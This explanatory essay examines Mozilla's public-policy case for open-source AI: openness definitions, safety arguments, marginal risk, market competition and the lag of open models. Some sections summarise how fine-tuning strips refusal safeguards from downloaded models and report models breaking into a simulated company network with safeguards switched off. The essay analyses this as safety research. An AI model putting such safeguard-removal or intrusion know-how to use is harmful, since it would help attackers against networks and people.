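# Linda Griffin and Mozilla's policy case for open-source AI

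## Who Linda Griffin is and what Mozilla means by open AI

Linda Griffin runs global public policy at Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox web browser. Mozilla argues that AI which outsiders can download, inspect and change can be safer than AI its makers keep to themselves, and can reduce a few companies' control over the technology. Griffin's department makes that case to lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and Britain.

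Mozilla's case concerns foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT runs on one. Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service. Developers of open-weight models let people download the weights but may keep everything else secret. Open-source AI goes further by letting anyone use, study, modify and share the system, and by providing the components needed to do so. People who work on open-source AI disagree about how much of the training data those components should include, and Mozilla has taken a position on this.

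### Griffin's career and her own words on AI

Griffin grew up on the west coast of Ireland and studied politics and classics in Dublin, then international politics at Aberystwyth. According to an older biography, the International Institute of Communications' *Linda Griffin*, she also helped set up the China programme at a London think tank and lived in Shanghai, where she taught languages and wrote textbooks. She then moved into policy consulting, with clients that included Kofi Annan's Africa Progress Panel and the government of Singapore.

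At Facebook she led policy communications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She then built the public affairs department at King, the mobile games developer, and became the group's vice president for public policy when Activision Blizzard bought King. Her last post before Mozilla was at Kry, which Tech Policy Press' *Linda Griffin* describes as Europe's largest health tech start-up. She also co-founded and chaired the European Tech Alliance, a lobby of technology companies that started in Europe and were trying to grow there. Her experience at both one of the largest American platforms and growing European firms is useful now that she argues about concentrated power in AI.

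Linda Griffin was Mozilla's head of global public policy by 26 February 2025, when the Blue Owl Group's *The Open Internet Guardian* (2025), an episode of the podcast "Winging It", introduced her in that role. Neither her Tech Policy Press biography nor the shorter one on SXSW London's *Linda Griffin* page gives the date she joined Mozilla. Her remit covers AI, competition, privacy, security and platform accountability across all of Mozilla's organisations.

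The record of Griffin's own statements about AI is very small. The podcast's hosts advertised a conversation about "her current work at the forefront of AI governance and open source AI", which identifies her subject but none of her positions on it. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press contains only the biography. Mozilla's papers shouldn't be read as a record of her opinions, because other people signed them and several of the most important predate the earliest dated evidence of her being at Mozilla.

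### Who speaks for Mozilla

The name "Mozilla" covers several organisations. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation is the parent of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. Mozilla.ai builds open-source AI tools. According to Mozilla, its president, Mark Surman, and chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, coordinate the portfolio from a separate management company.

Those two have done most of the public talking about AI. In July 2026, when American companies were urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, Krikorian (2026) explained in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* why Mozilla had signed their open letter. Surman followed in August with a post on what openness means. Below them are several specialists. Jenn Taylor Hodges was writing about American privacy law on Mozilla's blog in 2022, Maximilian Gahntz has worked on European AI rules, and Nik Marda co-wrote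 Mozilla's main framework for openness. Ayah Bdeir led AI strategy until she left to run Current AI, a funding partnership for public interest AI that she joined in January 2026 (Graham, *Open Source Is Mischief*).

Griffin's team does much of its work without bylines. In December 2026 it was recruiting an AI policy manager, and the duties listed in Jobmeerkat's *AI Policy Manager at Mozilla* (2026) give some idea of how Mozilla forms a policy position. The manager drafts papers and briefs, then gets agreement on them from the product, legal and communications teams and the leadership. A text produced this way represents the organisation's position, even if one person signs it.

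Mozilla first set out an AI policy in 2020. Its white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, called for AI that leaves people with some agency and for companies that answer for the harm they cause. Open source was not the main theme then, but it had a central place in the February 2024 update, *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*. Between the two papers, ChatGPT was released and Mozilla published its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness in October 2023, which more than 1,800 people signed. Since the update, Mozilla has added a campaign for Public AI, its name for AI that governments, non-profits and open communities build as a public good.

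### The parts of a model

Programmers who release ordinary open-source software share the source code they wrote, so anyone can read the program, change it and build it again. A foundation model has no single equivalent of source code. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the training data should count as the source code of the weights, or whether the weights themselves are what people would prefer to modify, and they leave the question open.

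Access to the weights makes the most difference to an ordinary user. A hospital or small company can download the model and run it on its own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or hire any host it likes. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the organisation's own data, and can keep that data on site. Researchers need the weights too, since they cannot study the inside of a model through a chat window alone.

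Code comes in several kinds. Inference code runs the finished model. Training code and the scripts that clean and filter the data let others repeat the process on different material, or work out how a training choice affected the result, such as how much text the model memorised. Evaluation code and test questions let outsiders check a developer's claimed scores. These checks require care because, as Basdevant and colleagues point out, differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters can shift a model's score considerably.

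People need a model's training data to understand why it behaves as it does. Researchers have found hate speech in Common Crawl, a snapshot of the web that many developers train on, and they could do so only because it is public. Outsiders can also see what a developer was aiming for if they have the example dialogues used to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and the human preferences used to train it to favour some answers over others.

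What people can do with each of these files also depends on its documentation and licence. A file may be close to useless without a description of how its makers built it, and its licence may forbid some uses even if anyone can download it.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It carries over the four freedoms of software, which are to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. A developer must release the weights and the code for preparing the data and training the model. The developer must also publish either the data or a description of it detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer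 selected, labelled and filtered it, and which parts other people can obtain.

That choice was a compromise, but a defensible one. Some data, most obviously medical records, cannot be shared legally or ethically. Krikorian's introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another example. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If every open-source model had to publish its training data, these models would not qualify, even if the broadcaster was willing to share everything else.

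Mozilla backed the definition, and Sam Johnston took that as a betrayal. In a December 2024 essay, summarised in Best of AI's *A Forgotten Manifesto* (2024), he argued that nobody can check a model for bias or security flaws without its training data, and that Mozilla had therefore broken with the openness its own manifesto promises. The charge of betrayal seems overdone, given the Māori recordings. But his narrower point about studying a model has support from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which wrote the definition. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) illustrates the value of open-source AI with an experiment on Olmo, a language model from the American non-profit Ai2. Researchers added new facts to the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them, which required the full dataset and the model's saved intermediate states. Nobody could run that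 experiment on a model whose developer had satisfied the OSI's definition by describing its training data without releasing it.

Hardly any prominent model meets the OSI's definition of open-source AI. In August 2026 Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI requires. The ten criteria printed beside that finding are from the OSI's older definition for software, which has no clause on training data. Olmo and the Swiss national model, whose makers released weights, data and training code, were evidently not among the sixteen. In the same publication Mozilla uses "open" in a weaker sense, to mean downloadable weights, unless it states otherwise. Most of its figures on price, performance and popularity therefore describe open-weight models, although the title refers to open-source AI.

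The OSI itself still considers the matter open. In November 2026 it announced *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of gatherings on the definition's future, and it had already held the first one.

### Openness by degrees

Mozilla had meanwhile been working on a different approach to the question. On 29 February 2024, it and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than forty people from start-ups, non-profit laboratories and civil society to a workshop, the Columbia Convening, to decide what "open" should mean for foundation models. A paper followed in May, and its authors included Surman, Bdeir and Marda, as well as Stefano Maffulli of the OSI and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. The year before, the OSI had publicly refused to call Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model open source. The group wrote a descriptive framework rather than attempt a definition, which would have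 been hard to agree on, and they stated explicitly that the framework contained no definitive list of requirements.

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts into three groups. Some writers treat openness as a gradient, such as the six levels of access that Irene Solaiman proposed in 2023, which run from fully closed to fully open. Others score it, as a group at Radboud University did by rating models on thirteen criteria. The OSI classifies a system as either open or not. The Columbia framework applies the gradient to each component separately, so a model can have fully open weights but closed data. It also covers the system around the model, including the chips it runs on, the interface, any content filters and the hidden instructions an operator adds. Basdevant and colleagues included the system partly for safety reasons, because the same model can be used in a well-guarded product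 or a poorly guarded one.

The paper also includes two terms that policymakers often use. "Marginal risk" is the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. "General-purpose AI model" is the EU AI Act's legal category for foundation models, and providers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of what the Act calls "systemic risk."

A revised version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in 2026 under the title *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*. Presenting it in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, Surman stressed that it prescribes no single correct level of openness and leaves developers and regulators to weigh each case. That is in slight tension with Mozilla's support for the OSI's definition, which sets a threshold. The two are compatible if the framework is used to describe a model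 and the definition to decide what to call it. White took roughly this approach in 2024 in *The Model Openness Framework*, which criticised developers for falsely promoting models as open source and sorted models into three classes by what their makers had released. The lowest class requires only the parts needed to use a model, and the highest requires everything, all under open licences.

Describing openness as a gradient encourages readers to assume that more is better. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), three legal scholars, also divide AI into components, from computing power to labour, but they deny that openness in any one of them is desirable in itself, because it will serve some goals and undermine others. The Columbia authors would probably not object to that principle. But their guide to the components mostly describes what more openness can enable, with occasional cautions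 about privacy, so anyone using it to make a decision would have to look elsewhere for the drawbacks.

The first version of OLMo (Ai2's earlier spelling), from February 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 show how widely models released as "open" can differ. *Rethinking the AI Race*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Llama 4's terms.

| Component | OLMo | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final weights, plus more than 500 checkpoints saved during training | Final weights |
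| Training data | Full datasets | Not public |
| Training code | Released, with evaluation code and training logs | Not released |
| Licence | Standard open-source licence | Meta's own; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |

For many purposes the difference hardly matters. A developer who wants a private chatbot can download and fine-tune either model without needing the parts Llama 4 doesn't release, and very few companies reach its licence's threshold of 700 million users. The difference matters a good deal when something goes wrong inside the model, for example if it keeps repeating a false accusation against a real person. An outsider can train Llama 4 further to avoid the subject and hope that this holds. With OLMo, the outsider can also find the source in the training data, delete it and retrain the model, which Basdevant and colleagues think is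 the only dependable way to remove information. Retraining still takes a great many expensive chips, which neither developer provides for free.

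## Does openness make AI safer?

Mozilla's argument that openness makes AI safer starts with outsiders checking models. An outsider who can trace a fault to a model's training data doesn't have to wait for the developer to notice it. Mozilla's leaders made this argument to governments in the autumn of 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

People at the summit disagreed about open source. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a session on unpredictable advances in AI, said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from Linux, the free operating system. But he asked how anyone could prevent the misuse of large AI models once they were open to everyone. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of technology, called for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized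 global divides*.

### Mozilla's argument in 2023

Mozilla and Columbia University timed an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, to coincide with the summit. The signatories admit that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they say the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They argue that openness will help independent researchers understand a model's risks sooner, give regulators better tools for monitoring large systems, and help new companies that want to build AI responsibly get started.

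The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against harm to society as a whole. That view is easy to reject, but a person can oppose publishing the weights of a particular model without holding it. The letter's vague wording probably helped it attract signatories. Executives at Meta and Mistral, which release open-weight models, signed alongside the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa, and the letter says its signatories disagreed about how developers should release open-source AI.

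Surman and Camille François, a Columbia professor, added some detail a week later in *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They complained that the debate offered a choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear, and proposed relying on well-designed regulation, open markets and open source instead. They wrote that a handful of people in a few places were making the decisions about AI, and that most of those affected had no say. This affects safety as well as power, because a small group that misjudges a danger needs outsiders who can notice the mistake.

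They were fairly pleased with President Biden's executive order of 30 October. It dealt with present harms such as discrimination as well as more speculative ones, asked the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition, and told the Commerce Department to collect views on open-weight models. They regretted that America still had no comprehensive privacy law. They were less pleased with Bletchley, because the talk there was of companies regulating themselves and of licences for large language models. They argued against licensing by quoting the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expected it to concentrate the industry further and perhaps make the risks worse.

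The essay claims more than its evidence supports. Its example of successful scrutiny is the discovery of critical bugs in open-source tools for building AI. Those tools are ordinary software, which a programmer can read line by line. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so finding a flaw takes experiments, and many flaws have no obvious patch. It also says that "proprietary technologies are just as likely to be abused", citing internet history in general. Even if that's right, it doesn't show how bad the abuse would be or whether anyone could stop it.

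The claim about independent research has better support. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites a method of reading and adjusting a model's internal activity that improved results on a standard truthfulness test by 18%. The method requires access to the model's internals. Some safety measurements also need the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which several closed services do not provide.

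### Safety as a property of the whole system

François and colleagues reported on the second Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Twelve people had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and more than 45 came to discuss it, including staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They called the result "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety", and it contributed to the French government's AI summit the following February. Like the 2023 texts, the meeting predates the first dated evidence that Griffin worked at Mozilla.

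Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) reports that the participants started from the premise that no model is safe for every purpose. Whether a model causes harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with what checks. François and colleagues give the example of speech-to-text tools that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that the tools had added racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. Nobody intended this harm, and the same errors would matter far less in a tool for drafting shopping lists.

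Most of the agenda is practical work for people who build products on open models. Closed models usually come with filters that check users' inputs and the model's answers, but developers using open models have to assemble their own. François and colleagues found that the available filters mostly handled English text, and found no open test for child safety. They wanted affected communities to help design safeguards. They also wanted research on AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, because actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Mozilla and Columbia later launched ROOST, a project that builds free safety tools, to fill some of these gaps.

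Krikorian took the idea further in a June 2026 interview, Hendrix's *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and determines its next prompt. Krikorian said that a good harness makes the same model 10 to 20% better at coding, and that policymakers focus too much on the model and too little on the harness.

He is probably right, but his point complicates the case for releasing weights. A developer can only test a model with the harnesses that exist at the time, and somebody may write a better one a year later. The developer of a closed model can then test it again and tighten the rules, but if the weights are already public, the new harness works on every copy.

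At the convening, François and colleagues concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and excluded attacks by the motivated, experienced adversaries critics worry about most. They had a decent reason, since the public argument about openness had mostly overlooked accidents. But an attacker who downloads a model also builds the system around it, and will leave out the filters.

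### What a developer gives up on release

The case against releasing the most capable models' weights has three parts, and some supporters of open models make it too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes mostly from researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the first problem, which is that once people can download weights, nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

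Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. By then it has already learned the dangerous facts, and learning to refuse doesn't erase them. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer will consistently undo existing protections. Companies sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model to their own documents.

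Finally, a developer can monitor how people use a closed model and act on what it finds, but it can't see what they do with a model that runs on their own machines. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so closed models aren't perfectly safe. But OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky, and it can suspend an account or strengthen a filter for all its users. A developer can't take those last two steps after giving the weights away.

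### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would still work once a stranger had the model. They reasoned that if a model had never learned the dangerous material, an attacker would have very little to recover. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Some were trained on the full text and others on a version filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The researchers measured the models' knowledge of that biology with questions about related but harmless facts.

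The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist and clears any document with fewer than two of them, which covers more than 90% of the text. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then picks out which of the remaining documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the main training set's documents.

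The effect was hard to measure because a model could score 46% on the public multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects held up.

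The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of science the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models whose protections were added after training. One of those later protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text.

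O'Brien and colleagues demonstrate a large gap in the method. When they gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The harmless dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small and weaker than others of their size, so the result may not carry over to the best open-weight models.

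This is encouraging for Mozilla. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the fifth name on the Joint Statement, had the original idea, and the team released its models so that others could study them. Several large developers had mentioned filtering their own training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders could check such claims much better if they could see the data. But the developer has to do the filtering before training. Openness doesn't make anyone do it, and a user who downloads an unfiltered model can't make it ignorant of the unwanted material afterwards.

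### Marginal risk as models improve

Defenders of open release usually respond to concerns about misuse by asking about marginal risk. If a poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, a model that repeats it adds very little risk. Security specialists have long reasoned this way about hacking tools. François and colleagues quote two writers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, who argued in 2024 that publishing such tools helps defenders more than adversaries, who will often get them anyway.

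Asking for a baseline is fair, because almost any useful technology looks dangerous without one. Mozilla was similarly sceptical in March 2024, when it urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models and said it would answer claims about "unknown unknown" security risks (Mozilla, 2024).

Much more is now known about the hacking risk. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers try to break into. In April the institute had reported the first model to get through an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test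 in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

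Working without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. But the conditions favoured them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate evaluation in which that model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not break into fully hardened targets.

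That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, although the institute thought its results supported the rating. OpenAI reserves it for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Perhaps the testers mean different things by "hardened". Either way, an intrusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out now costs less than many people's monthly phone and internet bills.

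The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and stressed in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. That caveat is important for a closed model but hardly applies to an open-weight one, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the safeguards off. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If the lag is still about that long, people will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability sometime in 2027.

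The marginal risk argument can't justify being the first to make a dangerous ability downloadable. An example would be an open-weight model that lets an unskilled person break into a defended network overnight. Existing tools don't allow this, and the closed models that could do it refuse most such requests, so the first open-weight model with this ability would add a good deal of risk. The second would add much less, because attackers would already have the first. Every later developer could then truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though the danger created by the first release remained. The argument works well for most open releases, because they trail behind what is already available.

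Filtering the training data probably wouldn't help much here either. O'Brien and colleagues removed facts that appear in a small share of documents. But a model that can write and debug software has already learned a lot of what an intruder needs to know, and few developers would remove programming from their training data.

### Bug-finding tools for defenders

Mozilla has seen first-hand how AI can help defenders. According to Chief Organizer's *Artificial Intelligence Risks Open Source and the Internet* (2026), Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 large organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Firefox team had access, and Krikorian told Hendrix that the model found a "slew of exploits" in code that contributors had been reading for decades.

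Firefox's code was open all along, but public scrutiny missed these flaws until a closed model found them, which complicates the 2023 argument. Access to code is less useful than the Joint Statement suggests if nobody has the skill or time to examine it properly. But open code now lets any volunteer with a similar tool check for flaws, while users of a closed program have to trust its owner to do so.

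Krikorian responded with an op-ed in the New York Times, "It's the End of the Internet as We Know It". He told Hendrix that writing software and finding bugs had both been hard, which had kept the internet in a rough balance. AI has now made both easier. Much of the internet relies on free software that very few people maintain. OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, had two maintainers when its Heartbleed bug caused a worldwide scare. Attackers could do severe damage if they find the remaining flaws first, so Krikorian wants to use the same AI tools to find and fix them. He noted that Anthropic had pledged roughly $4 million to help open-source projects do this, and he wants every company that relies on such software to make a similar contribution.

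He is persuasive about the danger and about who needs help. But he asks for access for "the right people under the right measures", which describes a vetting scheme for a closed model at least as well as it describes publishing weights. Anthropic could give Mythos to every maintainer of important free software without releasing the weights. Krikorian would object that the maintainers would then depend for their security on a company that could raise the price or withdraw the service. An open-weight model would free them from that dependence and reach maintainers whom no company thinks to invite, but it would also reach attackers on the same day.

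That timing matters because repairs are slow. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers maintain cURL, a data-transfer tool that Krikorian says is on every PlayStation. In 2025 they received 181 reports of bugs and vulnerabilities, roughly as many as in the previous two years, according to *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026), an essay that a forum user, Zorro, reposted. Someone has to check each report, write a fix if the flaw is real, and get it onto the machines that run the software. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Maintainers would gain most from having the strongest bug-finding tools some months before everyone else, with paid help to work through the results.

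## Does open AI spread power?

A maintainer who relies on one company's bug-finding tool has to accept that company's prices and rules. Mozilla thinks closed AI will put most people and businesses in the same position. *Owners, not renters*, the strategy Mozilla published in January 2026, compares the AI provider to a landlord who can change the terms at any time.

Open models could weaken that control. A start-up can download a model and build on it instead of paying to train its own. A customer who dislikes one host's prices can move the same model to another host. A government can run the model on computers inside its own borders, where no foreign company can switch it off.

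Mozilla admits that closed AI is winning for now and says the reason is convenience. A developer can get a prototype working in minutes with a single request to a large provider, which supplies the chips, model, filters and billing together. The open equivalents come from dozens of separate projects that rarely fit together well. Mozilla.ai is therefore building any-suite, a set of tools meant to make open models just as easy to start with. Mozilla cites as a precedent the free software behind early websites, such as Linux and the MySQL database, which developers adopted because together they were easier to use than commercial products. Mozilla also calls computing hardware "the choke point", but none of its five plans for 2026 deals with hardware.

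### When a government cuts off a model

In June 2026 a US export-control order made two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for about 20 days, according to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026). Customers could do nothing about it. Surman (2026) used the episode in his Fortune article, *Mozilla President*, to urge "middle powers" such as Canada to build open-source AI together. He pointed to Canada's new AI strategy, the EU's plans to favour open source in government purchasing, and a British fund for open-source developers.

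The episode is good evidence for Mozilla's argument about control, because anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines could have carried on working. But owning a copy of one model doesn't guarantee access to the next. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker (2026) cites a Reuters report that China was considering its own limits on foreign access. Companies can also stop releasing weights without a government order. Meta and Alibaba built much of their reputation in AI on open-weight models, yet the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid connection.

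Surman's economic evidence is weaker. He cites a finding that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. That finding is about ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy and very little to run. A large AI model uses expensive chips every time it answers a question.

### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla's preferred evidence that openness can break a monopoly is its own browser, Firefox. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of the market, and Mozilla says Firefox brought that down to 55% within a few years. According to Baker, Google released Chrome in 2008, advertised it on its own heavily visited pages, tuned its other products for it and set the default browser on Android phones. Firefox's share shrank and is still small.

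Chrome's success complicates Mozilla's argument because Chrome is built on Chromium, which is also open source. Microsoft gave up its own browser engine, the part that turns code into a web page, and now builds on Chromium. Mozilla warns that if it had to abandon its engine, Gecko, Chromium would be the only one left that works across different companies' devices. Anyone can copy Google's code, but its wide adoption has increased Google's influence over the web.

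Firefox has recently regained some users in Europe, helped by the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer people a real choice of browser. On phones, this means a screen listing several browsers. According to Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, people have picked Firefox on these screens more than six million times, or about once every ten seconds. Independent researchers compared Firefox use in the EU with use in 43 other countries over the 15 months before and after the screens appeared on iPhones. They estimated that daily use on iPhones was 113% higher than it would have been without the law. On Android, where Firefox already had many more users, it was 12% higher.

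Firefox was free and open source in all of those countries, so openness can't explain the difference. A law on its own isn't enough either. Mozilla's *Building Competitive Digital Markets* concedes that choice screens from earlier antitrust cases had no measurable effect, and attributes the new results to careful testing and enforcement. About 310 million desktop and laptop computers in the EU still have no equivalent choice screen. Openness helped Mozilla build an alternative, and regulation helped people find it after a larger company had gained control over how browsers reached users. Mozilla's AI strategy recounts this history but omits the role of regulation.

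### How far behind open models are

An open model can hold down the price of a closed one only if it does roughly the same job. Mozilla announced when it launched its *State of Open Source AI* report in July 2026 that the performance gap had "narrowed to just 3%" (Mozilla (2026)). The report's own figures show that the gap didn't narrow steadily. According to Shrivastava, closed models led by 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and almost nothing in February 2025, and the lead then grew again to 3.3.

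The 0.5% and 3.3% figures also appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which describes the change as the gap reopening. Stanford HAI took them from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, had 1,454. The difference is 49 points, or 3.3% of 1,503.

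That percentage means very little, because only the differences between ratings matter on this scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 2% even though no model had changed. It's more useful to apply the chess formula, which implies that with a 49-point lead, voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−49/400))). That's a modest advantage in conversation, but the gap is larger on harder work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete long computer tasks by themselves, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*.

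Epoch AI measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its previous study. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

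Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same difference between secret and public tests. Researchers have also made two estimates for hacking, one given in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the other made by the British AI Security Institute and reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

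| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

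Open models' lag of about half a year behind closed ones matters little to a company that wants to summarise its invoices. But until an open model catches up, only a few closed developers offer the newest abilities, and they can charge more for them.

### Prices, use and the Chinese lead

Competition from open models seems to have made older AI capabilities much cheaper. Three years ago, using a model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly $20 per million tokens, and now it costs about $0.40. Shrivastava says Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which forced rivals to cut their prices in 2024. Better chips and software would have lowered prices anyway, though it is hard to say by how much. But if Mozilla is even partly right, open models have also saved money for people who never used them.

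Mozilla also argues that open-source AI is cheaper, citing a 2025 survey that the consultancy McKinsey conducted in collaboration with Mozilla. Mozilla reports that 60% of decision-makers in the survey said their implementation costs were lower than with proprietary tools. This figure reflects what managers believe about their costs, and managers who chose open tools have some reason to think they chose well. It also doesn't cover the cost of running the system over the following years. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study that used prices instead. The study found that closed models cost users six times as much on average but still had about 80% of the market by usage, and that moving suitable work to open models could save about $25 billion a year.

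Mozilla's survey of developers partly explains why more customers don't switch. Published accounts of the survey's size range from "950+" to 1,494 people. Of the respondents, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Among companies with more than 1,000 employees that had begun using AI, the figures were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. Large companies can pay a closed provider for help getting its models to work, but they have trouble buying equivalent help for open models. The freedom to change supplier is less useful to customers who can't find another supplier that offers proper support.

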